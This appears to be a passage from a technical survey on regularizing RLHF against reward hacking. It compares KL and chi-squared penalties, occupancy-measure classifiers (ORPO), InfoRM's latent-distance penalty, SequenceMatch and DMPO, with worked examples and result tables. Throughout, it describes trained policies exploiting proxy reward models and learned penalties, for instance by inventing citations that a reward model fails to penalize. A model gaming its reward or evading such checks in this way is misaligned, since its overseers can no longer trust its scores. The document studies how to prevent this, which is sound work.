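If the code differentiates both terms as written, the KL runs used a reversed KL penalty, and the χ² runs used the same penalty plus half of χ². This is exact for freshly sampled responses and approximate once PPO reuses them. At equal coefficients, the χ² runs therefore always had the stronger penalty, and no run used the standard KL penalty.

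Reversing the divergence matters for reward hacking. Raising a one-in-a-million response to 1% costs 0.082 under the usual KL and about 0.010 under the reversed one, and the reversed cost stays near 0.010 however rare the response was. Tang and Munos give the policy that is optimal under a reversed KL penalty:

$$\pi=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\frac{\beta}{\nu-r},$$

where $\nu$ is larger than every reward and makes the probabilities sum to one. In the four-response example from the previous section, with a coefficient of 1, this policy gives the wrongly scored response D 89% of the time and earns an average true reward of 0.08. The ordinary KL-optimal policy earned 0.15. Under the mixed penalty of the χ² runs, D gets 0.9% and the average true reward is 1.00, the same as for pure χ². So the mix hardly weakens χ², but the KL runs may have been a poor representative of KL.

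#### Evidence from larger models

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested the KL variants on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained on math problems with automatically checked answers and computed the KL terms token by token.

Training was stable with the log-ratio in the reward, where it has the correct gradient. With the log-ratio as a loss, training was unstable at two of four coefficients for Qwen and three of four for Llama. The longer KL term was stable as a loss, but training collapsed when it was in the reward. The negative entries in the table suggest that the term can then reward the policy for abandoning responses that the reference gives, which may explain the collapse. The χ² term with $1/z$ would have the same fault.

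Models trained with the correct gradient also did better on mathematics and on science questions outside the training task. This gives some reason to think that a standard KL penalty would have beaten the KL runs of Laidlaw and colleagues, although a reward based on checking answers is much harder to hack than a 70-million-parameter reward model.

#### Getting the χ² gradient right

Adding the two parts of the gradient for $z+1/z-2$ cancels the $1/z$ and leaves $2(z-1)\,\nabla\ln\pi$. A developer who wants to penalize $\beta\chi^2$ can therefore subtract

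$$2\beta\,(z-1)$$

from each response's reward and treat it as a fixed number. Without the factor of 2, the penalty has the right direction but half the intended strength. For KL, the same cancellation leaves $\ln z$, the penalty that RLHF has traditionally subtracted from the reward.

For the square-root form, the term to subtract is $\lambda z/\sqrt{\chi^2}$, with χ² estimated from the current batch. Laidlaw and colleagues derive this term for ORPO and use it in their other environments, where a classifier must estimate the ratio. For single responses, the two models' log-probabilities give the ratio directly. The formula divides by zero at the start of training, when the policy still equals the reference, so the estimate of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ needs a small lower limit.

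PPO also takes several training steps on one batch, so after the first step the responses come from a slightly outdated policy $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$. Zhang and colleagues point out that the KL term in GRPO does not correct for this. Multiplying the sampled term by $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ does. Differentiating the whole product as a loss then gives the full gradient, even on the first step, when the multiplier equals one. The multiplier also adds noise, because such ratios vary widely for long responses, as Shah and colleagues note.

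### The coefficient sweep

The reference model scores 16.37 under the stand-in for the true reward. Training without a penalty lowers the score to 9.16. The table gives the median score at each coefficient, with the standard deviation over five seeds.

| Coefficient | χ² runs | KL runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00008 | 9.20 ± 0.68 | 8.80 ± 2.24 |
| 0.00025 | 14.05 ± 3.27 | 9.48 ± 1.02 |
| 0.0008 | **16.94 ± 0.07** | 8.84 ± 0.42 |
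| 0.0025 | 16.84 ± 0.08 | 14.22 ± 2.81 |
| 0.008 | 16.71 ± 0.11 | 12.73 ± 2.75 |
| 0.025 | 16.59 ± 0.11 | **16.81 ± 0.27** |
| 0.08 | 16.43 ± 0.07 | 16.52 ± 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 16.22 ± 0.10 | 16.33 ± 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 16.13 ± 0.10 | 16.25 ± 0.13 |

At its best coefficient, each penalty prevents a loss of about 7 points and adds about half a point to the reference. The two best results differ by 0.13 points, roughly one standard error, and Laidlaw and colleagues picked both coefficients by looking at that same score. At a coefficient of 0.8, both policies ended 0.12 to 0.24 points below the reference, although a very strong penalty should return the reference model. Some side effect of training therefore changes the score by about as much as the gap between the penalties.

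The range of workable coefficients is better evidence for χ². The χ² runs beat the reference at five coefficients spanning a factor of 100, while the KL runs beat it at two, spanning a factor of about 3. The optimal-policy formulas suggest a reason for this difference. Cutting a χ² coefficient tenfold makes any response at most ten times as likely, which adds at most 2.3 to its log-ratio. Under the usual KL penalty, the same cut multiplies the differences between responses' log-ratios by ten.

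A wide range is useful because a coefficient just one step weaker than the best lowers the median sharply, by 2.9 points for χ² and 4.1 for KL. A cautious developer would choose a coefficient one step stronger than the best, which still improves on the reference by 0.47 points with χ² but only 0.15 with KL.

The best χ² coefficient, 0.0008, was much smaller than the theorem's. Laidlaw and colleagues chose their coefficients as multiples of the proxy's standard deviation, from 1 down to 0.0001, which implies a standard deviation near 0.8. The theorem's always-safe setting is then $\lambda=0.8$. A coefficient of 0.0008 on plain χ² would be equally strong only if χ² were 250,000, far beyond the region where the bound guarantees anything. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the good result at this setting, which is an empirical finding.

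#### A second judge

The team also had GPT-4o-mini compare the trained policies' answers with the reference model's, using a benchmark called AlpacaEval.

| | Coefficient | Median win rate | Range over five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| χ² runs | 0.0008 | 52.8% | 52.0% to 54.0% |
| KL runs | 0.025 | 51.5% | 11.9% to 53.8% |

The best KL seed did about as well as the best χ² seed, but another KL seed lost 88% of its comparisons. Five runs are too few to estimate how often such failures happen. Still, a developer who trains only once cares more about the risk of a failure like this than about the difference in medians.

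The failed seed also casts doubt on the 8-billion-parameter reward model used as a stand-in for the true reward. Its scores have a standard deviation of 0.27 over five seeds, so no seed's score can be more than 0.54 points from the average. If the win rates come from the same five runs, as the matching coefficient suggests, this model gave a nearly normal score to a policy that GPT-4o-mini judged much worse than the reference. The policy would then have partly exploited both reward models, and the sweep may overstate how well some of the weaker penalties worked.

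#### Related evidence and model size

Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern to this sweep in their χPO experiments on preference training, where χ² had a clear advantage at poor settings and none at the best ones.

Pythia-1.4B is a very small model by current standards, and a 70-million-parameter proxy is unusually easy to hack. A larger proxy would make fewer errors, which should shrink the benefit of any penalty, but a larger policy may be better at finding the errors that remain. These results cannot show which effect is stronger.

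### Choosing a coefficient

1. **Measure the proxy's spread.** Sample several responses to each of a few hundred prompts from the reference model, and score them with the proxy. Subtract each prompt's average score, then compute the standard deviation $\sigma$. The policy cannot choose its prompts, so score differences between prompts have no effect on training, and the theorem holds equally well for the centred scores. If the standard deviation is 0.8 overall but 0.5 within prompts, centring lowers the always-safe $\lambda$ from 0.8 to 0.5.

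2. **Estimate the correlation.** Have people, or a judge that is much more reliable than the proxy, score the same responses, and centre those scores in the same way. Take the lower end of the confidence interval for $r$ and compute $\lambda=\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $r=0.6$ this is 0.4.

3. **Convert it if the penalty is on plain χ².** The matching coefficient is $\beta=\lambda/(2\sqrt{\chi^2})$ at the largest χ² the developer will accept. For $\lambda=0.4$, it is 0.4 at a χ² of 0.25 and 0.02 at a χ² of 100.

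4. **Sweep downward from there.** The theoretical value is a cautious starting point. Weaken the penalty by a factor of about 3 at a time and train several seeds at each value. Very large ratios can destabilize training, so the penalty on a single response needs an upper limit. In their other environments, Laidlaw and colleagues found that numerical errors stopped training when they removed this limit.

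5. **Compare the policies on a held-out judge.** The judge must not be the proxy, and the prompts must be new. Look at the worst seed as well as the median. When the scores of different seeds begin to spread apart, the cliff is close: at the first χ² coefficient that failed, the standard deviation jumped from 0.07 to 3.27. Go back to the last stable value, and then one step stronger.

6. **Confirm the choice with a different kind of judge.** Use fresh prompts again, because the winner of a sweep partly owes its score to luck. Have people read a sample of the responses too, since two reward models trained on similar data can share the same blind spots.

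## Estimating the occupancy ratio for text

The simplest way to estimate an occupancy ratio is to run both policies, count how often each one visits each state, and divide the counts. Liu and colleagues do this in the gridworld, where the robot has a limited number of positions. Counting fails for text because a history state contains every token so far and almost never occurs twice. Suppose a model picks between two equally likely tokens at each step. There are about a trillion possible texts of 40 tokens, so the chance that any two of 1,000 sampled responses begin with the same 40 tokens is less than one in a million. Nearly every history in the policy's sample therefore appears once there and never in the reference's sample, which makes the estimated ratio infinite even if both samples came from the same model.

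A developer can instead multiply token probabilities, train a classifier to tell the two models' samples apart, or compare the samples on a set of features.

### Multiplying token probabilities

For history states, token probabilities give the exact ratio. The developer runs each of the policy's responses through the policy and the reference model, adds up the differences between their token log-probabilities, and exponentiates the sum. The reference model only has to score existing text, which it can do for all tokens in parallel.

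However, training and monitoring use averages of this ratio, and sampled averages become unreliable over long responses. For independent tokens, the per-token values of $1+\chi^2$ multiply, so a χ² of 0.01 per token compounds to 1.7 over 100 tokens and to about 21,000 over 1,000. The earlier example, in which a model shifts each token from 50/50 to 55/45, has exactly this χ² per token. The table gives the number of sampled responses needed to estimate each divergence with a standard error of 10%.

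| Tokens | χ² | Responses needed for χ² | KL | Responses needed for KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.7 | 410 | 0.5 | 400 |
| 500 | 144 | 12,600 | 2.5 | 80 |
| 1,000 | 21,000 | 1.6 million | 5.0 | 40 |

KL and χ² are equally hard to estimate for responses of 100 tokens. As responses get longer, KL becomes easier to estimate because it is a sum over tokens, so the errors partly cancel, while χ² becomes harder because it involves a product over tokens, so the errors multiply.

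A batch that is too small usually underestimates χ². At 1,000 tokens, the median response has a ratio of about 150, but the mean is 21,000, and half of that mean comes from the 0.1% of responses with the highest ratios. A batch of a few hundred responses will probably contain none of these. The estimated χ² can therefore stay steady for many batches and then jump a hundredfold, even though the policy has hardly changed.

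Developers can make the average more stable by capping each ratio. In the 1,000-token example, a cap of 1,000 lowers the average ratio from 21,000 to about 390, and no single response can dominate it. But a response that has become a million times as likely then gets the same penalty as one that has become a thousand times as likely, so the cap removes much of the extra protection that χ² offers against rare responses with wrongly high scores.

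Another option is to truncate the product, for example by multiplying only the ratios of the last 100 tokens. In the example, this keeps χ² near 1.7 however long the text gets, but it ignores the earlier tokens. Suppose the policy opens half its answers with a sentence that the reference would write once in a million responses, and then continues just as the reference would. Every later token has a ratio of one, so the penalty is zero once the opening has dropped out of the window, even though the reference would almost never have reached this text.

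For a summary state, such as the contents of a file system, the developer cannot compute the occupancy ratio from token probabilities alone and has to estimate it from samples.

### Training a classifier

A classifier needs only samples from the two policies. It is a network that takes a state-action pair and outputs a number $d$, which should be high for pairs typical of the policy and low for pairs typical of the reference. Its training loss is

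$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\big[\log(1+e^{-d(s,a)})\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}}\big[\log(1+e^{d(s,a)})\big].$$

The output that minimizes this loss is the logarithm of the occupancy ratio. To see why, take a single pair on which the policy spends a share $p$ of its time and the reference a share $q$. The pair contributes $p\log(1+e^{-d})+q\log(1+e^{d})$ to the loss. The derivative of this with respect to $d$ is

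$$\frac{q\,e^{d}-p}{1+e^{d}},$$

which is zero when $e^d=p/q$. The loss is convex in $d$, so this point is the minimum. A sufficiently flexible network can reach it on every pair at once.

In the maintenance example, the machine is broken 47.4% of the time under the careless policy and 8.3% under the reference policy. A perfect classifier would output $\ln(47.4/8.3)\approx 1.74$ for the broken state, and exponentiating this gives the ratio of 5.7. If the two policies were the same, the best output would be zero everywhere and the loss would be $2\ln 2\approx 1.386$. A loss near this value means the classifier cannot distinguish the policies, either because they are alike or because it has not learned enough.

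### The ORPO algorithm

ORPO, the algorithm of Laidlaw and colleagues, builds such a classifier into PPO. Each iteration has six steps:

1. Run the current policy and collect $n$ trajectories, meaning complete runs of states and actions.
2. Run the reference policy and collect another $n$ trajectories.
3. Train the classifier on both sets by gradient descent.
4. Estimate χ² as the average of $e^{d}-1$ over the policy's own samples.
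5. Replace the reward of every step in the policy's trajectories with
$$R'(s,a)=\tilde R(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{\widehat{\chi^2}}}\big(e^{d(s,a)}-1\big).$$
6. Update the policy with PPO on these new rewards.

With $\lambda=0.4$ and an estimated χ² of 0.25, a pair that the policy visits three times as often as the reference does loses $0.8\times 2=1.6$ points of reward. A pair that it visits half as often gains 0.4 points, which pushes the policy to visit it more often. For a KL occupancy penalty, step 5 subtracts $\lambda d$ instead.

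The derivation in the paper subtracts $e^d$, without the $-1$. Omitting the $-1$ makes no difference in an environment that never ends, because it changes every step's reward by the same amount. It would matter for text, because a fixed penalty on every token adds up over a long response, so the policy could raise its reward by stopping early. The $-1$ makes the penalty zero wherever the two policies agree.

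To keep the exponential from producing extreme values, ORPO clips the penalty on each step to a fixed range and leaves out the top and bottom 1% of samples when estimating χ². The clipping limit varies from 0.1 in the pandemic simulation to ten billion in the glucose simulation, where it can only prevent numerical overflow.

Leaving out the extremes would greatly change the estimate for long texts. In the 1,000-token example, the top 1% of responses account for nearly 80% of the average ratio. Without them, the estimate of χ² falls to about a fifth of its true value. Since this estimate is in the denominator, the penalty on the remaining responses becomes about 2.2 times as strong, which at least errs on the side of caution.

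#### Accuracy and ablations

Laidlaw and colleagues checked the classifier's accuracy in the glucose simulation by plotting its output for each state against the exact log-ratio. They judged the match to be good but gave no error figure. The check did not cover the ratio for state-action pairs, which gave their best results in that environment.

They also changed parts of ORPO while keeping the best coefficient for each environment. The table gives the median true reward.

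| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ORPO | −1.15 | −10.68 | −47.5 | 9.17 |
| Policy trained before classifier | −1.24 | −11.51 | −48.2 | 8.97 |
| Clipping limit 10 times lower | −1.18 | −10.77 | −47.7 | 9.21 |
| Clipping limit 10 times higher | −1.24 | −10.73 | −47.9 | 9.20 |

The clipping limit has little effect within this range. The order of training matters more. Updating the policy before the classifier means penalizing the policy with an outdated classifier, and the results were worse in all four environments. The difference was largest in the pandemic simulation, where the spread between seeds also grew from 0.15 to 0.40.

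These tests did not vary how long the classifier trains, although the original code trained it too little. Liu and colleagues report that in the traffic environment, the classifier's loss stayed at about 1.4 throughout training, which is what it would get by guessing. When they gave it 200 passes over the data in each iteration, the loss fell below 0.2, so the two policies were easy to tell apart. Some of that drop may come from memorizing the samples, so a developer should also track the loss on held-out samples.

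The square root in step 5 may explain why ORPO worked despite this. When the outputs are small, shrinking them all by a factor of 100 weakens the penalty by only a factor of 10, because the estimate of χ² shrinks too. A poorly trained classifier can therefore still push the policy in roughly the right direction.

Longer training made the policies safer by some measures. In the gridworld, the share of time spent on pairs that never appeared in the reference's samples fell from 0.025% to 0.003%. The worst-case score from the max-min comparison rose from −27.5 to −8.8 in the glucose simulation and from −19,600 to −13,500 in traffic. But the true reward improved in only two of the four environments.

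It also increased total training time from 5 to 10 hours in the traffic simulation and from 7 to 37 hours in the glucose simulation, even though the classifier was a small network with two layers of 256 units.

### How many samples a classifier needs

Liu and colleagues also prove a bound on the classifier's error. Let $L$ be the true occupancy ratio, $\hat L$ the estimate, and $n$ the number of samples from each policy. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

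$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}}\big[\,|\hat L-L|\,\big]\;\le\; C\left(\gamma'+\sqrt{\frac{\log(M/\delta)}{n}}\right)^{1/2}.$$

$M$ is the size of a finite list of functions that approximates everything the network can represent, and $\gamma'$ reflects how coarse that approximation is. If $\gamma'$ is negligible, the error shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many samples. The same term appears in the convergence guarantee for the max-min method, and running more iterations cannot remove it.

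The proof assumes that the samples are independent, that the network can represent the true log-ratio exactly, and that all ratios lie between two fixed limits. The constant $C$ depends heavily on those limits. If ratios stay between 0.1 and 10, the full formula in the proof requires more than $10^{17}$ samples to guarantee an average error of 0.1. Widening the limits to 0.05 and 20 multiplies that number by more than 1,000. Classifiers need far fewer samples in practice, so the bound is useful for its rate but not for deciding how many samples to collect.

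The bound's assumptions fit text poorly. Ratios over long responses routinely leave any narrow range, and consecutive states of one response are far from independent. The bound also measures the error under the reference's distribution, which gives almost no weight to behaviour that the reference rarely shows. In the earlier example, training raises the probability of one response from one in a million to 1%. A classifier that missed this change and output a ratio of one instead of 10,000 would have an average error of only $10^{-6}\times 9{,}999\approx 0.01$, even though this response accounts for nearly all of the χ² divergence of 100.

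### What changes for text

Both teams used classifiers only outside language models, so a classifier's behavior on text must be inferred from how the method works and how it has failed elsewhere.

Two language models can be too easy to tell apart. Suppose the reference model's responses average 200 tokens and the trained model's average 300, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 40. Length alone then identifies the model 89% of the time and gives a χ² divergence of about 520. If longer answers are harmless, most of the penalty is for a harmless change, and a more worrying one, such as a rise from 1% to 3% in the share of responses containing false claims, adds little to it.

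A difference in style can let the classifier separate the two sets of samples completely. Suppose every response from the trained model contains a stock phrase that appears in none of 1,000 reference responses. The reference's true rate could be anything below about 0.3%, so the ratio could be anything above about 330. The classifier can then always lower its loss by making its outputs more extreme, so its output depends on how long it trained and on any limit the developer set, rather than on the ratio. Liu and colleagues saw something similar in traffic, where the classifier's output became infinite for some pairs. They treated these as pairs that the reference never visits.

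The opposite error is harder to notice. In the pandemic and glucose simulations, the classifier's outputs stayed small for every policy. Liu and colleagues suspect that it was either undertrained or unable to detect rare events.

The classifier must also adapt to a policy that changes at every iteration. With too few updates, its loss can get stuck, as it did at 1.4. For text, the classifier would probably have to be a language model itself, so the longer training that helped in the simulations would take far more compute.

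Sampling from the reference model adds computation. Steps 1 and 2 of ORPO generate equal amounts of text from the policy and the reference, so the reference must generate responses token by token, whereas the probability product only requires it to score existing text. A developer can avoid repeated generation by storing a large set of reference responses and reusing them. In their published algorithm, Liu and colleagues collect the reference trajectories once, before training starts. However, a classifier trained hundreds of times on the same reference responses may memorize them and would then classify any unfamiliar text as the policy's. Stored samples also go out of date if the model works with live tools or real users.

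Finally, a policy can exploit a learned penalty just as it can exploit a learned reward. The policy gains whenever it produces text for which the classifier's output is wrongly low, and there are far more possible texts than positions in a gridworld. Once the exploited text appears in the samples, the next round of classifier training can correct the error, but only if the classifier trains enough to learn it.

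The choice of divergence affects how much the policy can gain this way. The χ² version limits the reward for fooling the classifier, because $e^d-1$ can never fall below −1. Under the KL version, the policy earns $-\lambda d$, or 20λ for an output of −20, and this reward has no upper limit unless the developer clips it.

Classifier-based occupancy penalties already did worse than no penalty in the gridworld at the two weakest χ² coefficients, with median true rewards between 0.53 and 0.65, compared with 2.35 for no penalty. Action χ² penalties, which need no classifier, gave 2.65 and 3.87 at the same coefficients. An inaccurate or shifting penalty could explain this, although the experiment does not rule out other causes.

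### Measuring distance in a feature space

A developer can reduce each response to a vector of numerical features and compare vectors instead of texts. A few dozen features are few enough that the available data can describe the reference's distribution, and they can leave out differences that do not matter, such as exact wording.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) takes the features from inside the reward model. Its reward model, InfoRM, compresses the prompt and response into a latent vector, then computes the score from it. Training aims to make the latent vector reveal as much as possible about which response people prefer and as little as possible about the text otherwise. Both are expressed as mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. This is meant to remove misleading cues, such as length, before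 they affect the score.

The penalty, called IBL, depends on how far a response's latent vector $h$ lies from those of the supervised fine-tuned model. If $m$ is the mean of that model's vectors and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

$$D^2=(h-m)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-m).$$

The Mahalanobis distance $D$ measures how far a response is from the reference mean in standard deviations, taking correlations between features into account. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A response that differs from the mean by 2 on the first feature has $D^2=4$, while one that differs by only 0.5 on the second has $D^2=25$, because the reference responses vary much less on that feature.

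Miao and colleagues also use this distance as a warning signal. If the reference's vectors follow a multivariate normal distribution, then $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution (which is not the χ² divergence). They flag a response if the probability of a distance at least that large is below 1%. With two features, the threshold is $D^2=9.2$, so the method would flag the response at 25 but not the one at 4. The share of flagged responses, which they call the Mahalanobis outlier probability, should be about 1% for the reference model. They use this share to tune hyperparameters and to decide when to stop training.

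#### Comparison with a KL penalty

Miao and colleagues argue that the usual KL penalty restricts the policy too much because it acts on the probability of every token. If a model rewords all its answers, the KL penalty is high even if their content is unchanged. IBL adds no penalty for the rewording as long as the latent vectors don't change.

The two penalties are more closely related than this contrast suggests. For a normally distributed reference, $D^2/2$ is the negative logarithm of the reference's probability density, up to a constant. Averaged over the policy's responses,

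$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[D^2]=D_{\mathrm{KL}}+H_\pi+\text{constant},$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence between the two models' latent vectors and $H_\pi$ is the entropy of the policy's vectors, a measure of their variety. Penalizing the squared distance is therefore like penalizing KL in the latent space while also discouraging variety. A policy that gave every response the latent vector $m$ would have no penalty at all, although its occupancy measure would be very different from the reference's. A KL penalty, even one computed in the latent space, would catch this collapse.

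For the same reason, the squared distance does not give the same protection as χ². Like KL, it grows with the logarithm of how rare a response is, and Theorem 5.1 does not apply to it.

#### Results and blind spots

Across four language models and 15 datasets, Miao and colleagues found that responses that hack the reward lie far from the supervised model's responses in InfoRM's latent space, while normal responses from the same trained policies stay close to them. In head-to-head comparisons with the supervised models, policies trained on InfoRM consistently won more often than policies trained on a standard reward model, and adding IBL raised their win rates further.

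GPT-4 judged these comparisons and also decided which responses counted as reward hacking in the latent-space analysis. The results are good evidence that the latent space separates the kinds of hacking that GPT-4 recognizes. The results are weaker evidence about subtler kinds, because GPT-4 would label those responses normal in the analysis and could also prefer them in the comparisons.

A deeper problem is that the features come from the proxy. Like any summary state, InfoRM's latent vector can omit something the true reward depends on. Suppose the reward model maps real and invented citations to the same latent vector. A policy that starts inventing citations then keeps its score and receives no penalty. Features from a separate model, or a few the designer chooses by hand, would at least not omit all the same information.

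Describing the reference by a single mean and covariance can also mislead. If the reference either refuses a request or answers it in full, the mean lies between the two groups. A half-answer that the reference would never give could then have a smaller distance from the mean than either of its usual responses. A classifier trained on the same features avoids this problem because it does not assume a shape for the distribution.

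### What each estimate needs and how it fails

Token probabilities are the natural choice of estimate when the state is the full history, and a classifier or a feature distance is the natural choice when the state is a summary of that history.

| | What it needs | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Product of token probabilities | Log-probabilities from both models; history states; the same environment for both | The estimated χ² is low in most batches and jumps in a few; many ratios sit at the cap |
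| Classifier | Fresh policy samples, reference samples, and enough training in every iteration | The loss stays near 1.386 although the models' outputs clearly differ, or falls to almost zero while the outputs grow without limit; training and held-out loss drift apart |
| Distance in feature space | A feature extractor that keeps everything the true reward depends on; enough reference samples to estimate a mean and covariance | The distance stays small while human readers or an independent judge see worse responses; responses become more alike |

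## Long texts and multi-turn agents: methods with an occupancy term

A language model learns from text that people wrote, but when it generates, it continues its own text. After its first mistake, the prefix is unlike those in its training data, so the model is more likely to make another. In imitation learning, this is called compounding error. SequenceMatch and DMPO are training methods with an occupancy term, designed to reduce compounding error rather than reward hacking.

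Suppose a model makes a mistake at 1% of tokens as long as the text so far is good. If it recovers from every mistake, a text of 500 tokens contains about five bad ones. If it never recovers, about 400 of the 500 tokens come at or after the first mistake.

Agents that work over many turns have the same problem. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) bounds how fast two policies can diverge in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If the policies' action distributions are at most $\alpha$ apart in every situation, each turn adds at most $\alpha$ to the distance between their distributions over histories. With $\alpha=0.01$, the bound reaches 0.5 after 50 turns.

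Ordinary training cannot teach a model to recover from its own mistakes. It computes its loss only on prefixes from the data, so the loss does not depend on what the model does after it makes a mistake.

### SequenceMatch

*SequenceMatch* (Cundy and Ermon, 2023) treats text generation as an imitation problem. The state is the text so far, and the action is either the next token or a backspace. Training uses no reward. It brings the model's occupancy measure (defined as in the opening section) close to that of human text, which takes the place of the reference policy.

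The choice of divergence determines whether the model's own mistakes count. Ordinary training minimizes the KL divergence of the data from the model, which is an average over the data and gives no weight to texts that the data never contain. The KL divergence in the other direction is infinite as soon as the model writes such a text. Cundy and Ermon instead take the χ² divergence of the data from an equal mixture of data and model. To see how it behaves, suppose the data contain a single correct text, which the model writes with probability $q$. The mixture gives that text probability $(1+q)/2$, so the divergence between whole texts is

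$$\frac{1}{(1+q)/2}-1=\frac{1-q}{1+q}.$$

This is 0 for a perfect model, 0.46 at $q=0.37$ and 1 for a model that always errs, so it stays finite.

#### One network instead of two

Comparing occupancy measures usually requires a second network, called a critic, such as the classifier in ORPO. The critic learns to score the data higher than the model's own text, while the model learns to raise the score of its text. Training the two in turn is often unstable. Cundy and Ermon avoid this by adapting IQ-Learn, an earlier imitation algorithm that derives the critic from the model itself.

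A language model outputs a number called a logit, $\ell(a\mid s)$, for each possible token, and turns the logits into probabilities. Adding 5 to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged, so ordinary training ignores their overall level. SequenceMatch uses that level to hold a value for the text so far:

$$V(s)=\log\sum_{a}e^{\ell(a\mid s)}.$$

It then reads each logit as the critic's score for the token plus the discounted value of the resulting text $s'$. The critic's score is therefore

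$$r(s,a)=\ell(a\mid s)-\gamma V(s').$$

The same logits define both the policy and the critic, so one loss can train both. That loss has terms for human texts and terms for texts the model generated. The terms for generated texts give training some influence over what the model does after a mistake.

#### The backspace

A wrong token can make recovery impossible, because every continuation still contains it. The backspace deletes the last token. Human texts contain no examples of its use, so Cundy and Ermon add some by inserting a random token followed by a backspace at a small share of positions.

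The backspace also allows several histories to lead to the same text. A model can reach "AB" by writing A and B, or by writing A and C, deleting C and writing B. The text is therefore a summary state, and its occupancy is no longer a simple product of token probabilities. A model that has made a mistake can delete it and return to a state that occurs in human writing.

#### Results and cost

Cundy and Ermon fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on web text. The table gives MAUVE, which measures how closely generated text resembles human text on a scale from 0 to 1, and perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts human text. Unlikelihood training adds a penalty for repeated phrases.

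| Training | MAUVE (higher is better) | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.85 ± 0.03 | 6.99 |
| Ordinary, with backspace | 0.84 ± 0.02 | 7.02 |
| Ordinary, with unlikelihood | 0.89 ± 0.02 | 7.10 |
| SequenceMatch | 0.91 ± 0.02 | 7.13 |

Adding the backspace alone did not help, so the gain depends on the new loss. SequenceMatch's lead over unlikelihood training is within the error, which is estimated from only two draws of 1,000 samples.

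On an arithmetic task with 5,000 training questions, SequenceMatch beat ordinary training with and without the backspace. It got 85–90% of the answers right with the χ² mixture but only 60% with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. In four demonstrations, Cundy and Ermon started the answer with wrong digits, and the model deleted them every time. Only two of the four printed answers are correct, though Cundy and Ermon report three in the caption.

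Training is slower because it requires generating text and evaluating a more complicated loss. For texts of 1,024 tokens, a step took about 5.4 times as long as in ordinary training, even though the team reused generated texts and sampled new ones only every 16 steps. For the short arithmetic problems, a step took less than twice as long.

### DMPO: an occupancy constraint in preference training

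Shi and colleagues applied an occupancy constraint to agents a year later. Their method, DMPO, extends DPO to pairs of whole trajectories, one preferred and one rejected. DPO works for single responses because the unknown constant in its reward formula depends only on the prompt, which both responses share, so it cancels. Over several turns, each state has its own constant, and these don't cancel because the two trajectories pass through different states.

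Shi and colleagues therefore replace the KL penalty on actions with a KL penalty on occupancy measures. If any occupancy measure were possible, the best one would be

$$\mu^*(s,a)=\frac1Z\,\mu_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(s,a)\,e^{r(s,a)/\beta},\qquad\text{so}\qquad r(s,a)=\beta\ln\frac{\mu^*(s,a)}{\mu_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(s,a)}+\beta\ln Z.$$

The whole problem now has a single constant $Z$. The loss assumes that the judge compares the trajectories' discounted total rewards. Over $T$ turns, the total contains $\beta\ln Z$ multiplied by $1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}$, a sum that differs between trajectories of different lengths. DMPO divides each total by this sum, so the constant cancels when the totals are compared.

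Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025) object in *SDPO* that this length normalization lacks a rigorous justification. The normalization also assumes that the judge compares average rewards instead of totals. With $\gamma$ near 1, a success worth one point counts as 0.2 after 5 turns and as 0.05 after 20.

#### Why early turns count more

The states are full histories, so the environment's probabilities cancel and the occupancy ratio at turn $t$ is the product of the action ratios up to that turn. The action at turn $k$ appears in the ratio for turn $k$ and in all later ones. Counting turns from zero, its total weight is

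$$\phi(k,T)=\frac{\gamma^k+\gamma^{k+1}+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}}{1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}}=\frac{\gamma^k(1-\gamma^{T-k})}{1-\gamma^T}.$$

The loss is the DPO loss with these weights:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\sum_{k}\phi(k,T_w)\ln\frac{\pi(a_k^w\mid s_k^w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_k^w\mid s_k^w)}-\beta\sum_{k}\phi(k,T_l)\ln\frac{\pi(a_k^l\mid s_k^l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_k^l\mid s_k^l)}\right),$$

where $w$ marks the preferred trajectory and $l$ the rejected one. For a trajectory of five turns, the weights are:

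| $\gamma$ | First turn | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| near 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

At $\gamma=0$, only the first action counts. Even without discounting, the last of five turns gets a fifth of the first turn's weight, so no value of $\gamma$ gives all turns equal weight.

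#### An ideal that no policy may reach

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible for any policy to achieve the ideal occupancy measure, because each state must follow from the one before. Suppose every run has two turns, where the first earns no reward and the second earns 1. With $\beta=1$ and no discount, the formula for $\mu^*$ puts 73% of the weight on the second turn, but every policy spends half its turns there. Shi and colleagues call their loss a good approximation when the ideal measure can't be achieved.

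#### Results

The experiments cover three simulated tasks. In WebShop, an agent buys a product that matches a description. In ScienceWorld, it carries out elementary science experiments through text commands, and in ALFWorld it does household chores the same way. The preferred trajectories come from experts, and the rejected ones come from a model that Shi and colleagues fine-tuned on the expert data.

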